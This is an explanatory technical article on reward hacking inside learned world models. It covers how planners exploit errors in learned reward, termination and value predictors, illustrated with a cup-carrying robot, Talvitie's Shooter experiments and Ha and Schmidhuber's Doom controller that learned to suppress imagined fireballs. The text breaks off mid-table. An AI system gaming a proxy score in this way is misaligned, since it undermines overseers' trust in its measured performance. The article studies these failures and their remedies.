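# Reward hacking inside learned world models: how planners exploit learned reward and termination predictors

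## What a learned world model predicts and how plans are scored in it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a *world model*, a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, usually along with the reward and whether the episode ends. The agent can use this model to simulate actions, which is cheaper than trying them in the real world and avoids damage. A *planner* then searches for the simulated future with the highest predicted reward. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. *Model exploitation* means choosing a plan because the model overrates it. It is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a proxy for the intended objective while doing badly on the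 objective itself.

### A robot that carries a cup

Suppose a two-legged robot must carry a full cup across a kitchen without falling. Its *state* is the situation at one moment, described by joint angles, speeds, and the position and tilt of the cup. An *action* is one set of motor commands. After every action the robot is in a new state and receives a number called the *reward*. In this example, the reward is 0.5 for a step of steady progress with the cup level and 1 for a step of fast progress. A fall ends the episode. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

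The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and the *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 steps. A robot that walks forever and receives a reward of 0.5 per step therefore has a return of 0.5 × 100 = 50.

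This reward has no penalty for falling and doesn't need one, because a robot that falls loses everything it would have earned afterwards, about 50 points. But that loss comes entirely from the episode ending, so an agent that imagines its futures also has to predict when episodes end. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used an extreme case, a Doom level whose only reward was survival time.

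### The predictors and their training data

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) gives perhaps the clearest list of a world model's parts. Its agent, IRIS, plays Atari games and compresses each video frame into a short string of symbols. A Transformer (the type of network behind language models) takes in the symbols and actions so far. The next-state predictor then outputs the symbols of the next frame, the *reward predictor* (often called the "reward head") outputs the reward, and the *termination predictor* outputs whether the episode has ended.

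All of these predictors learn from recordings of the agent's own play. The next-state predictor is trained to match the frame that followed, the reward predictor to match the reward the game gave, and the termination predictor to match a yes-or-no flag for whether the episode ended. IRIS penalises wrong frames and wrong flags with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network gives the true answer less probability. For rewards it uses either cross-entropy or squared error, depending on the game. The agent then plays again, the model is retrained on the longer record, the policy is improved inside the model, and the cycle repeats. The termination predictor has fewer endings to learn from than the other predictors have frames or rewards, because each step supplies a frame and a reward, while an entire episode supplies at most one ending.

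Agents of the Dreamer family predict the *continuation probability*, which is one minus the probability of termination. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), the reward and continuation predictors in DreamerV3 take the model's latent state, an internal summary of the situation, as input instead of the camera image. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same layout for three recent variants. During training, the latent state draws on a real observation. In an *imagined rollout*, the model produces a sequence of states, rewards and endings without acting in the environment, so the reward predictor must score latent states that the model generated.

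Reward labels come from different sources. For Dreamer 4, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, derived yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks from events logged in 2,541 hours of human Minecraft play. Half of the clips in the agent's training mixture showed a player completing one of the tasks. Hafner et al. excluded those clips from the dynamics loss "to avoid optimistic generations", presumably because a model that learned dynamics mostly from successes would predict success too often.

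*Dream to Remember* (2026), which adapts robot policies inside a world model, uses a classifier trained on demonstrations to predict reward. The positive examples were states after the robot had completed the task, and the negative examples were a sample of the other states. The classifier also serves as the termination predictor, and a rollout stops once its confidence passes 0.90, partly so that the system cannot keep collecting reward for a finished task. The paper trains no reward predictor for a second world model, on the ground that the model is not accurate enough to optimise a policy inside it.

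### The score of an imagined plan

Let the planner consider actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ from a real state $s_0$. The model generates states $\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_H$, a predicted reward $\hat r_t$ for each step, and a predicted probability $\hat c_t$ that the episode goes on after step $t$. The plan's score is

$$\hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} w_t\,\hat r_t + w_H\,\hat V(\hat s_H), \qquad w_t = \gamma^t \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \hat c_i .$$

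The weight $w_0$ is 1, and each later weight is the discount times the predicted chance that the episode has lasted that long. $\hat V$ is the *value function*, a learned estimate of the return still to come from a state. The formula includes it because the robot may keep walking after the rollout ends.

Systems differ in how they compute the sum. IRIS cuts the rollout at the first predicted ending instead of multiplying by a probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the discount and the ending into one factor, γ × (1 − done). Dreamer 4 blends several versions of the sum, each of which switches to the value function at a different step. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps.

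*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) scores plans for robot joints and similar continuous controls with the same sum but without the continuation factor, which is equivalent to setting every $\hat c_t$ to 1. This is harmless when episodes can't end early. MMBench, a benchmark of 200 continuous control tasks, fixes the length of every episode and disables early termination, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In April 2025, the project's notes, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *TD-MPC2* page, announced support for tasks with terminations, which is off by default. With that support off, a planner for the cup robot would keep adding predicted rewards after a fall, so the penalty for falling would depend entirely on the reward predictor assigning almost no reward to a robot on the floor.

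Trained networks produce every quantity in the formula except γ, including the states that the other networks take as input, so each of these quantities can be wrong in a way that raises the plan's score. Evers (2026) also notes in *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis on planners of this type, that the planner optimises an estimate of the return and can therefore exploit errors in the dynamics model, the reward model or the value function. If there is a termination predictor, the planner can exploit its errors too.

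These errors affect a plan's score by different amounts. Suppose $H = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Steady walking earns 2.45 over the five steps, and the value function adds 0.951 × 50 = 47.55, for a score of 50. In a rival plan, the robot runs, earning 1 per step, and lunges at the third step. If it is still upright after the lunge, it finishes the run and can then walk steadily. If the lunge really leaves it standing 30% of the time, the plan is worth about 17.8. But if the termination predictor puts that chance at 97%, the plan scores about 51.0 and the planner chooses it, because the wrong probability multiplies every later term, including the value. For reward errors alone to have the same effect, the reward predictor would have to overrate the plan by more than 32 points in five steps, when the highest reward per step is 1. A much smaller error in the value function can change a close decision,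 since a 5% overestimate at the last state adds 2.4 points, about as much as the steady plan's five rewards combined.

### Searching for the highest score

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduces Newt, an agent trained on all 200 MMBench tasks at once. Newt plans with the procedure from TD-MPC2, which samples whole action sequences and refines them. At each decision, the planner draws a batch of action sequences from a bell curve with its own mean and spread for every future step, and adds some sequences that a learned policy proposes. It rolls out each sequence in the model and scores it, then adjusts the means and spreads to fit the sequences that scored well and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes only the first action. At the next step it plans again from a new observation, starting from the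 previous solution.

Hansen and colleagues found that early in Newt's training, after pretraining on demonstrations, planning in the model produced worse behaviour than following the pretrained policy. They attributed this to an inaccurate learned value function, so they kept the planner close to that policy at first and relaxed the constraint over the first 12% of training.

When the possible actions are few and distinct, as in board games, a planner can search a tree of possible futures instead. Most agents that do this descend from MuZero. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) and *TransZero* (2025) both describe its procedure. The root of the tree is the latent state of the current observation. Each simulation follows actions that look promising or that the search has seldom tried, then uses the learned dynamics to add a new state at the edge of the tree. The networks predict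 a reward and a value for that state, and the search uses them to update the average value of every state on the path back to the root. After the last simulation, the agent picks its action based on how often the search visited each one.

A current example is the agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which builds on EfficientZeroV2, a successor of MuZero. Agents in this line also train their policy and value networks on the search results, and EfficientZeroV2 computes the value target by averaging over simulated trajectories. A branch that the model overrates can therefore affect the training of these networks as well as the decision that prompted the search.

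Dreamer 4 does its searching during training, before it acts in the game. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded moment of play. The policy chooses the actions, the frozen world model predicts the resulting states, and the reward and value heads score them. Updates then make actions with better-than-expected imagined returns more likely. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) trains a policy for Atari *Boxing* in much the same way, using predicted terminations as well as predicted rewards. Optimising a learned score can improve real performance even when the score contains errors. Dreamer 4 trained without interacting with the real game, yet in 1,000 hour-long test episodes it crafted an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an imitation policy that started from the vision-language model Gemma 3, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes.

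This method gives up the correction that Newt gets from a fresh observation after every action, so the policy may spend its whole training in a slightly inaccurate simulated world. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), an overview of video models, notes that the imagined data depend on the current policy, so errors compound along the trajectories it chooses. It also notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states a policy visits after it has changed.

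### Three failures that look alike

People use "reward hacking" for several problems that need different fixes. Suppose the designer of the cup robot rewarded it for keeping the cup level but forgot to reward progress. The robot would stand still forever, holding the cup level. The predictors may be perfect here, with the predicted reward matching the environment's reward, but that reward is not what the designer wanted. Hansen and colleagues list such misspecified rewards among the risks of large TD-MPC2 agents. A better world model would not help, and might well lead the agent to the loophole sooner.

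In another case, the reward is specified correctly but the reward predictor is inaccurate. The robot holds the cup tilted away from the camera, water runs down the far side, and the predictor outputs 1 where the true reward is 0. Because this state can occur in the real environment, sending the robot there once and recording the true reward would add the missing example to the training data.

A state that cannot occur is harder to deal with. For example, the next-state predictor might generate a state in which the robot has let go of the cup, but the cup still hovers level beside its hand. No recording can contain a reward for that state, so the reward predictor has to extrapolate from similar states. Ha and Schmidhuber described the general pattern in 2018. The agent finds a policy that looks good under the learned dynamics but fails in the actual environment, usually because it visits states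 far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

Some generated states are possible in themselves but could not follow from the actions taken. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt building tasks inside the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model. After the player placed a few blocks, the model generated large structures that nobody had built. A reward predictor that labelled such a frame "wall finished" would describe the image correctly but reward work that never happened. Both this case and the hovering cup are *hallucinated states*, meaning states that the model generates but the real environment would not produce at that point, or at all.

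Executing the plan in the real environment usually shows which failure occurred. If the states and rewards match the predictions but the designer is still unhappy, the reward was misspecified. If the states match but the rewards do not, the reward predictor was wrong about real states. If the states differ from the predictions, the predictors were scoring hallucinated states. Reward hacking inside a learned world model covers only the last two failures, in which predictors are wrong about real states or have to score states that cannot occur.

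## How a learned reward predictor goes wrong on imagined states

A reward predictor can miss a reward that the environment would give (a *false negative*) or predict one that it would not give (a *false positive*). Suppose the cup robot can run safely and earn 1 per step, but the predictor outputs 0.3 for running. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, running scores 30 and steady walking scores 50, so the planner chooses walking. The robot then receives 0.5 per step, just as predicted, so the new recordings don't show the mistake. The reward predicted when the cup is tilted away from the camera is a false positive. If the predictor outputs 1 for every such step, the plan scores 100, the planner chooses it, and the first real reward reveals the error.

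False negatives make the planner pass over good plans, and these errors can go unnoticed for a long time. False positives steer the planner toward overrated states, but an agent that keeps acting in the real environment will discover the errors if it can reach those states. An agent trained entirely in imagination, like Dreamer 4, discovers them only after training.

How far a reward-prediction error spreads depends on which other parts of the agent learn from the predicted rewards. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2024) point out in *DreamSmooth* that DreamerV3's value function learns from predicted rewards alone, so the policy has no other source of information about the task. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, trains its value function on real experience and uses predicted rewards only for the steps it plans. DreamerV3's arrangement is still in use, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying quadrotors,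 takes it as the representative framework for learning from a world model.

### Rare rewards

Some tasks give a large reward at only a few moments of an episode. Lee and colleagues adapted RoboDesk, in which a robot arm had to push a block into a bin, push another block off the table and press a button. Each finished task earned 300 points, on top of small rewards, typically 0 to 10 per step. DreamerV3's reward predictor did not reliably detect the end of the second task, and the policy never got past the first. In a simulated earthmoving job, the predictor missed the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the policy often dropped them beside it. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the predictor missed most of the reward sources.

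Lee and colleagues explain this with the squared-error loss. If the true reward is 1 at a single step, a predictor that outputs 1 a step too late is wrong twice and has a loss of 2, while one that outputs 0 everywhere has a loss of only 1. The argument is incomplete, because a predictor can also spread its guess. If nine frames look alike and any of them could be the rewarded one, the best output is 1/9 on each, which adds up to the right total. But spreading the guess lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.89, so training only weakly favors it. The argument also doesn't directly apply to DreamerV3, which sorts rewards into bins and trains a classifier instead of using squared error. Lee and colleagues tested the classification, squared-error and absolute-error losses on RoboDesk, and reward prediction remained a problem with all three.

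They also tested two other explanations. Enlarging the reward predictor from 4 layers of 768 units to 6 layers of 1,280 made almost no difference. Drawing half of the training sequences from those that contained a rare reward did help, but the agent still learned more slowly than with their own fix, which is to blur the rewards in time before the predictor learns from them:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1 .$$

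Spreading a reward of 300 equally over nine steps puts about 33 on each, so a prediction that is one step early or late produces only a small error. Blurring the rewards this way improved results on RoboDesk, the earthmoving task and a task in which a robot hand turns a block. Each comparison rests on three training runs.

On Crafter, blurring the reward raised the predictor's detection rate for 15 of 19 achievements, but a symmetric blur lowered the agent's score. A symmetric blur puts part of the reward on steps before the event, so the predictor has to anticipate it. Lee and colleagues then tested a blur that moved reward only to later steps and one that moved it only to earlier steps. The agent scored best with the later-only blur, followed by the symmetric blur and then the earlier-only blur. The two predictors that had to anticipate events also produced false positives, predicting significant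 rewards at moments when the game gave none. Agents with world models can now do well on Crafter. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports 69.66% of the maximum reward on Craftax-classic, a fast version of the game, compared with 65.0% for humans and 53.2% for DreamerV3.

### Features that accompany reward

A predictor can also latch on to something that merely tends to occur together with reward. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, traced one such error to the way a world model's training losses add up. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, minimises

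$$\mathcal L = w_o \mathcal L_o + w_r \mathcal L_r + w_d \mathcal L_d ,$$

where $\mathcal L_o$ measures the error in the reconstructed image, $\mathcal L_r$ the error in the reward, and $\mathcal L_d$ the error in the predicted latent state. The weights are all 1 by default. But a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels supplies 12,288 numbers to match at every step, and the reward supplies one. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss, so the images largely determined what the latent state contained.

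In a task where a robot arm has to pull up a lever, Ma and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recordings. With the default weights, the model learned to predict that the lever moves when the arm moves. In one episode, the arm failed to lift the lever, and the model predicted the wrong movements and rewards. When they raised $w_r$ to 100, the model correctly tracked whether the lever had moved. Agents trained without the image loss learned slowly and erratically, because rewards alone carry too little information.

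HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. For each loss it learns a number $\sigma$ that minimises $\mathcal L/\sigma + \log(1+\sigma)$, and uses $1/\sigma$ as the weight. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the best $\sigma$ would equal the loss, so a reward loss of 0.01 would get a weight of 100. The added 1 reduces that weight to about 9.5, which keeps training stable. On robot tasks with camera images, HarmonyDream raised DreamerV2's results by 10 to 69 percentage points. But when *DyMoDreamer* (2025) used this kind of loss for an Atari agent with three additional loss terms, the agent did as well as with fixed weights on *Pong* and worse on *Krull*, *Boxing* and *Road Runner*.

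### States that lack the relevant information

Sometimes the latent state lacks information that the reward depends on. In RoboDesk, for example, the agent gets a reward when the block first touches the bin, but the camera can't capture the moment of contact. Changing the loss weights can't fix this, because the information is missing from the observations.

Imagined states can also lose information that the observations contained. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from the latent states of a Dreamer-type world model in a driving simulator. When the latent states drew on current observations, the classifier ranked a state with an obstacle above one without 85% of the time. For imagined states, this fell steadily to 71% after 15 steps, where chance is 50%. These results come from one training run and measure obstacle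 detection, not reward prediction, but a reward predictor that penalizes collisions would depend on the same fading information.

The error may begin before the reward predictor. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes failures of the encoder, which turns an observation into a latent state, from failures of the dynamics, and notes that later stages amplify early mistakes. A reward predictor may therefore give a sensible reward for the state it receives and still misjudge the plan, because that state is already wrong.

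Several recent methods address the shortage of reward examples. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) more often replays recordings on which the world model made large errors. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) starts with frequent rewards, which are easier to learn from but often depart from the real goal, and transfers what was learned to a policy with sparse rewards. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues train the reward predictor to output several steps at once. These methods change how the predictor learns from recorded experience, but they don't determine what it should output for a state that no recording could contain.

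### The malformed explosion

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies that question in a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets upward at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot, and earns 20 points for hitting a target's bullseye or 10 for hitting it anywhere else. The target then explodes, and the shape of the explosion shows which reward the agent received.

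The world model predicts each pixel of the next frame from a 7 × 5 pixel patch of the current frame, centred on that pixel. When a bullet is just below a target, it lies outside the patch for some of the target's pixels. The model cannot predict that these pixels are about to explode, so it produces a hallucinated state, a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

As with the hovering cup, no recording can determine what reward the malformed explosion should get. A reward function could assign this picture 0, 20 or −500 and still be correct on every screen the game can show. For planning, 20 seems best because the bullet did hit the bullseye. But that holds only for this model with this flaw, since a different model might draw the same picture after a miss.

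### Hallucinated reward error

Talvitie proposed judging the reward predictor on the states that the model generates. Start the model and the real game in the same state and give both the same actions. At step $t$, the game is in state $s$ and the model is in state $z$, which may differ. The *hallucinated reward error* compares the real reward in $s$ with the predicted reward in $z$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{hall}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\; \mathbb E_{(s,z,a)\sim H^t}\big[\,|R(s,a) - \hat R(z,a)|\,\big].$$

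Here $H^t$ is the distribution of such pairs at step $t$. The usual measure would compare $R(s,a)$ with $\hat R(s,a)$, so it would test the predictor only on real states.

Three theorems relate these measures to $\epsilon_{\text{val}}$, the average gap between the return the model predicts for a rollout and the return the rollout would really have. For the simple planner in the study, the loss compared with any other policy is at most $4/(1-\gamma)$ times $\epsilon_{\text{val}}$, plus a term for the planner's own shortcomings. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 40.

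Theorem 4 is the conventional bound. With rewards between 0 and $M$, and with $s'$ as the true next state,

$$\epsilon_{\text{val}} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\big[|R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)|\big] + 2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb E\big[1-\hat P(s'\mid z,a)\big].$$

The first sum is the reward error on real states. The second is the probability that the model generates a wrong state, multiplied by the largest possible reward error. The bound uses this largest error for every wrong state, even if the predictor gives that state a sensible reward.

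Theorem 5 removes that assumption and has no separate term for the dynamics:

$$\epsilon_{\text{val}} \le \epsilon_{\text{hall}} .$$

The proof works because both rollouts use the same actions, so each real reward can be compared with a predicted one. The gap between the two returns can't exceed the sum of the reward gaps at each step.

Theorem 6 shows that $\epsilon_{\text{hall}}$ is never larger than the right-hand side of Theorem 4, so the new bound is at least as tight. At steps where the model is in the correct state, the hallucinated reward error equals the ordinary reward error. At other steps, the error is at most $M$, which the second sum in Theorem 4 already accounts for.

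Suppose a bullseye occurs at the third step, the model always draws the explosion malformed, and everything else is right. If $M$ is 20, Theorem 4 bounds the error at 2 × 20 × 0.81 = 32.4, whatever the predictor outputs. For the same malformed explosion, Theorem 5 bounds the error at 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 if the predictor outputs 0, and at 0 if it outputs 20.

In the extreme case, a model whose states look nothing like the environment could still be ideal for planning, as long as its rewards were correct. Talvitie says some agents attempt this by training their dynamics solely to predict rewards, but cautions that reward sequences may be much harder to learn than state sequences, especially when rewards are rare.

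### The three Shooter experiments

The planner in the experiments tries every available action in the model. After each one, it runs 50 rollouts of 20 steps with random actions, then picks the action with the highest average return. Talvitie tested two ways of training the dynamics model. The standard method trains it to predict the next frame from a real frame. The second method also trains it to predict the next real frame from an imagined frame, which keeps errors from building up during rollouts.

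Talvitie combined each method with three reward functions. The first, written by hand, checked for an explosion at each target and subtracted 1 for a shot, and it was correct on every real screen. The second was a reward predictor trained on real states. The third was a reward predictor trained on imagined states, each labelled with the reward the real game gave at the same step of the parallel rollout. In each round, the agent collected 500 training rollouts, updated its models and played a 30-step episode. The results are averages over 50 trials.

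In the first experiment, the model used patches of 7 × 7 pixels, which are large enough to predict every pixel perfectly. Planning with a model trained the ordinary way did about as well as planning with a perfect model. With the handwritten reward function, training on imagined frames did slightly worse, because the data were noisier and the model less accurate. The reward predictor trained on real states beat the handwritten function because it happened to give reasonable rewards to slightly wrong screens, while the handwritten function required exact pixel patterns. The predictor trained on imagined states did better still, bringing performance level with ordinary training.

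In the second experiment, the bullseyes moved from side to side. A single frame doesn't show which way they are moving, so the model couldn't predict them. Ordinary dynamics training failed badly, because errors in predicting the bullseyes spread across the screen during a rollout. Training the dynamics model on imagined frames worked much better. With both kinds of dynamics training, the learned predictors beat the handwritten function, and the predictor trained on imagined states did best. With that predictor, even the agent with ordinary dynamics did better than random play.

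The third experiment used fixed bullseyes again, but with the narrower patches that produce malformed explosions. Ordinary dynamics training failed again. Training the dynamics on imagined frames also failed this time when Talvitie paired it with the handwritten reward function, and it did poorly with the predictor trained on real states. With the predictor trained on imagined states, the agent performed about as well as one that plans with a perfect model. The dynamics model still could not produce a correct explosion, but the predictor had learned what reward to assign to the malformed one.

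These failures are mostly false negatives. The handwritten function finds no proper explosion in the imagined frame, so it gives the hit no reward. Every imagined shot then loses 1 point and appears to earn nothing, so the planner has no reason to fire. The experiments show how badly a reward function that is flawless on real states can fail on a model's states, but they provide little evidence about planners that seek out states with overestimated rewards. Training on imagined states could leave some false positives in place. If the model predicts the same frame after a hit and after a miss, the predictor's best output is an average of the two rewards, which is too high for the miss.

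The theorems also assume that the environment is deterministic and that the rollout policy chooses its actions independently of the state. A policy that depended on the state would choose actions based on $z$ in the model and $s$ in the game, so the two rollouts would soon follow different actions. Talvitie argues that the second assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because random rollouts satisfy it and are by far the most common choice. But a Dreamer policy chooses every action based on the imagined state, so the theorems don't apply to it. The training method also requires restarting the real environment from chosen states and running it alongside the model, which is possible with a game emulator but mostly not with a robot in a kitchen.

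### Random errors and systematic errors

Some reward errors do not mislead a policy. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE, a method that samples rollouts and makes the actions in high-scoring ones more likely. If each reward carries fresh random noise that averages zero, the updates become less precise but are not biased, and averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise. A bias that favours some actions over others remains however many rollouts the agent averages. A trained reward predictor's errors are mostly systematic in this way, because a fixed network gives the same wrong reward to the same state in every rollout. The result on noise is more useful for deciding how carefully to label rewards.

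Timor and colleagues also derived a bound on the gap between a policy's true return $J$ and its return $\hat J$ in the model:

$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{\epsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + C\,\epsilon_{\text{dyn}} .$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest errors that the reward predictor and the dynamics make in any state, and $C$ depends on how sharply the rewards, the dynamics and the policy respond to small changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.05 per step can add up to 5 points, a tenth of the steady walker's return. The bound held in all 525 simulated test cases, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap. Like Theorem 4, the bound adds up reward errors and dynamics errors separately. It also assumes that every state has a true reward, but the malformed explosion has none.

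### Measured false positives in Dreamer-type agents

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of false positives. The researchers trained agents with two versions of Dreamer's latent dynamics on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move fast. Each agent imagined 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states. The researchers replayed the same actions in the simulator and subtracted the real reward at each step from the predicted one. They repeated this with five training runs per task. The model systematically overestimated the reward in imagined rollouts, but its predictions were accurate when it received a real observation after every step and imagined only one step ahead.

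The contrast suggests that the reward predictor works well on states close to real ones and that the errors come mainly from the imagined states. Berger and colleagues found that rollouts from unfamiliar states drift towards regions of the latent space that the training data cover well. A trained agent's data mostly show it performing well, so these regions tend to have high rewards. For example, the cheetah stumbles in a rollout, and a few steps later the model predicts that it is running again. Their evidence for the drift is plots of a few rollouts, and they present it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

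The overestimate is probably larger than what the agent would lose in practice. The policy chose each action for an imagined state, but the simulator applied it to a real state that might already have been different. An agent that observes the real state at every step would have chosen other actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner that uses a short horizon and replans at every step. In three training runs on one task, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and says replanning may also have helped.

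Some systems now account for such errors when they use the reward. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies, lowers the reward for apparent successes in rollouts that look hallucinated. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) deliberately does the opposite. It adds a term to DreamerV3's loss that makes imagined transitions with better-than-expected returns more likely, so that the agent tries them. This makes sense only if the agent can tolerate the mistakes that result.

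*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, reports a much larger gap, which needs to be treated with caution. It tests DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot in a maze almost never receives a reward. The paper's summary gives an average imagined reward of 1.50 after 500,000 steps, compared with 0.030 in the agent's stored experience, a ratio of 50. The agent's real return stayed below 0.05. But the ratio is already 50 after 100,000 steps (0.10 compared with 0.002), and dividing by a number so close to zero makes even small errors look large. Unlike Berger and colleagues, Khassanov also compares imagined states with stored ones without replaying the same actions. The summary's claim that three remedies together shrink the gap about 14-fold is a projection, not a measured result.

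Khassanov also claims that frequent rewards remove the problem entirely. Berger and colleagues found overestimates on tasks with frequent rewards, and Lee and colleagues found that rare rewards led DreamerV3 to predict too little reward. These findings may be compatible, since the tasks and measures differ. Replaying imagined actions in a task with rare rewards would be a better test than comparing averages.

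## How a learned termination predictor is exploited

As in the lunging robot example, one wrong continuation probability changes the weight of every later reward in a plan's score. Even small errors can therefore mislead a planner, especially if they recur at every step.

### Small errors about survival

Suppose the cup robot has a fast gait that earns 1 point per step, but at every step the robot falls with probability $p$. The return is

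$$V(p) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big[\gamma(1-p)\big]^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)} .$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a gait that earns 1 point per step and has a 5% risk of a fall at each step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 16.8. If the termination predictor puts the risk at 0.5%, the gait's estimated value rises to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9. Steady walking, which earns 0.5 points per step with no falls, is worth 50, so an error of 4.5 percentage points leads the planner to choose the worse gait. A reward predictor would have to predict almost 4 points per step instead of 1 to overrate the gait as much.

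If the predictor outputs $\hat p$ instead of $p$, the score is too high by

$$V(\hat p) - V(p) = \gamma\,(p-\hat p)\,V(p)\,V(\hat p).$$

The true and predicted returns both multiply any error in the predicted termination risk, so errors matter most for behaviour that is nearly safe. If the true risk is 1% and the predictor outputs 0, the score doubles from about 50 to 100. The same one-point error at a true risk of 50% raises the score only from 1.98 to 2.02.

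Such an error is hard to see in the training loss. In states where the robot uses the fast gait, predicting a 0.5% chance of a fall per step instead of 5% raises the average cross-entropy by about 0.07. If those states make up 1% of the recordings, the overall loss rises by about 0.0007. An agent that tries the gait in the real environment gets the missing data quickly, since the robot falls after about 20 steps on average.

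The opposite error, overestimating the risk of termination, can last longer, just as a missed reward can. If the gait is perfectly safe but the predictor outputs a 5% risk at each step, the gait scores 16.8 instead of 100, so the planner never tries it and never collects the data that would correct the predictor.

### When an early ending pays

Many tasks penalize every step until the job is done, to make the agent hurry. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step until it sets the cup on the table, which takes 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 18.2, while standing at the kitchen counter forever has a penalty of 100. Now suppose the termination predictor wrongly gives a 10% chance per step that the episode ends while the robot stands at the counter. The expected penalty there falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 9.2, about half the penalty for delivering the cup. The planner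 therefore sends the robot to the counter, where it stays and incurs the full penalty of 100.

Here the planner seeks predicted endings rather than overlooking real ones. If standing at the counter really ended the episode, the predictor would be right and the problem would be in the reward.

A predicted ending can also carry its own reward. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on text games using a world model that predicts the game's next message. In ScienceWorld, a game of science tasks, this message indicates when the episode is over. An action gets the highest possible value, 1, if the predicted message indicates success, and 0 if it indicates an ending without success. Otherwise, a value function estimates the chance of success. An action that is falsely predicted to succeed therefore scores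 at least as high as any alternative.

Gao and colleagues checked these comparisons by trying different actions from the same state in the real game. The comparisons favored the better action in 95% of the 378 pairs where the world model predicted that one action would end the episode, but in 62% of the 489 pairs where the value function scored both actions. The check includes only pairs with different real outcomes, so it leaves out cases in which the model predicted a success and both attempts failed.

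### The Doom experiment

The best-known example of an agent exploiting a learned termination predictor is a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber. It used the Doom level *Take Cover*, in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs and the agent can move left, move right or stay put. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute, and the level counts as solved if the agent survives 750 steps on average. The reward is the number of steps survived, so the score depends only on the death signal.

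Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and the probability that the agent dies. The imagined episode ended when that probability went above 50%. A random player survives about 210 steps, so the recordings probably contained about one death per 210 frames.

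The controller had only 1,088 weights. Its inputs were the 64 numbers for the current frame and the 1,024 numbers in the second network's memory. An evolutionary search tried 64 controllers at a time, scored each one on 16 imagined episodes and moved towards those that survived longest. The controllers never played the real game during training.

In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing during some imagined episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, and neither trick works in the real game.

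Ha and Schmidhuber point to the controller's access to the network's memory. In the imagined game, that memory is the game state and largely determines whether a fireball appears next. The controller reads the memory and changes it through its actions, so the search can find movements that steer it away from states that lead to fireballs. In the real game, the network still runs and supplies its memory to the controller, but that memory doesn't affect the monsters.

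### Adding randomness to the model

The second network predicts a mixture of several possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly the model samples from that mixture. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one for 100 episodes in the real game. The scores are steps survived, with the spread across episodes.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
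|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
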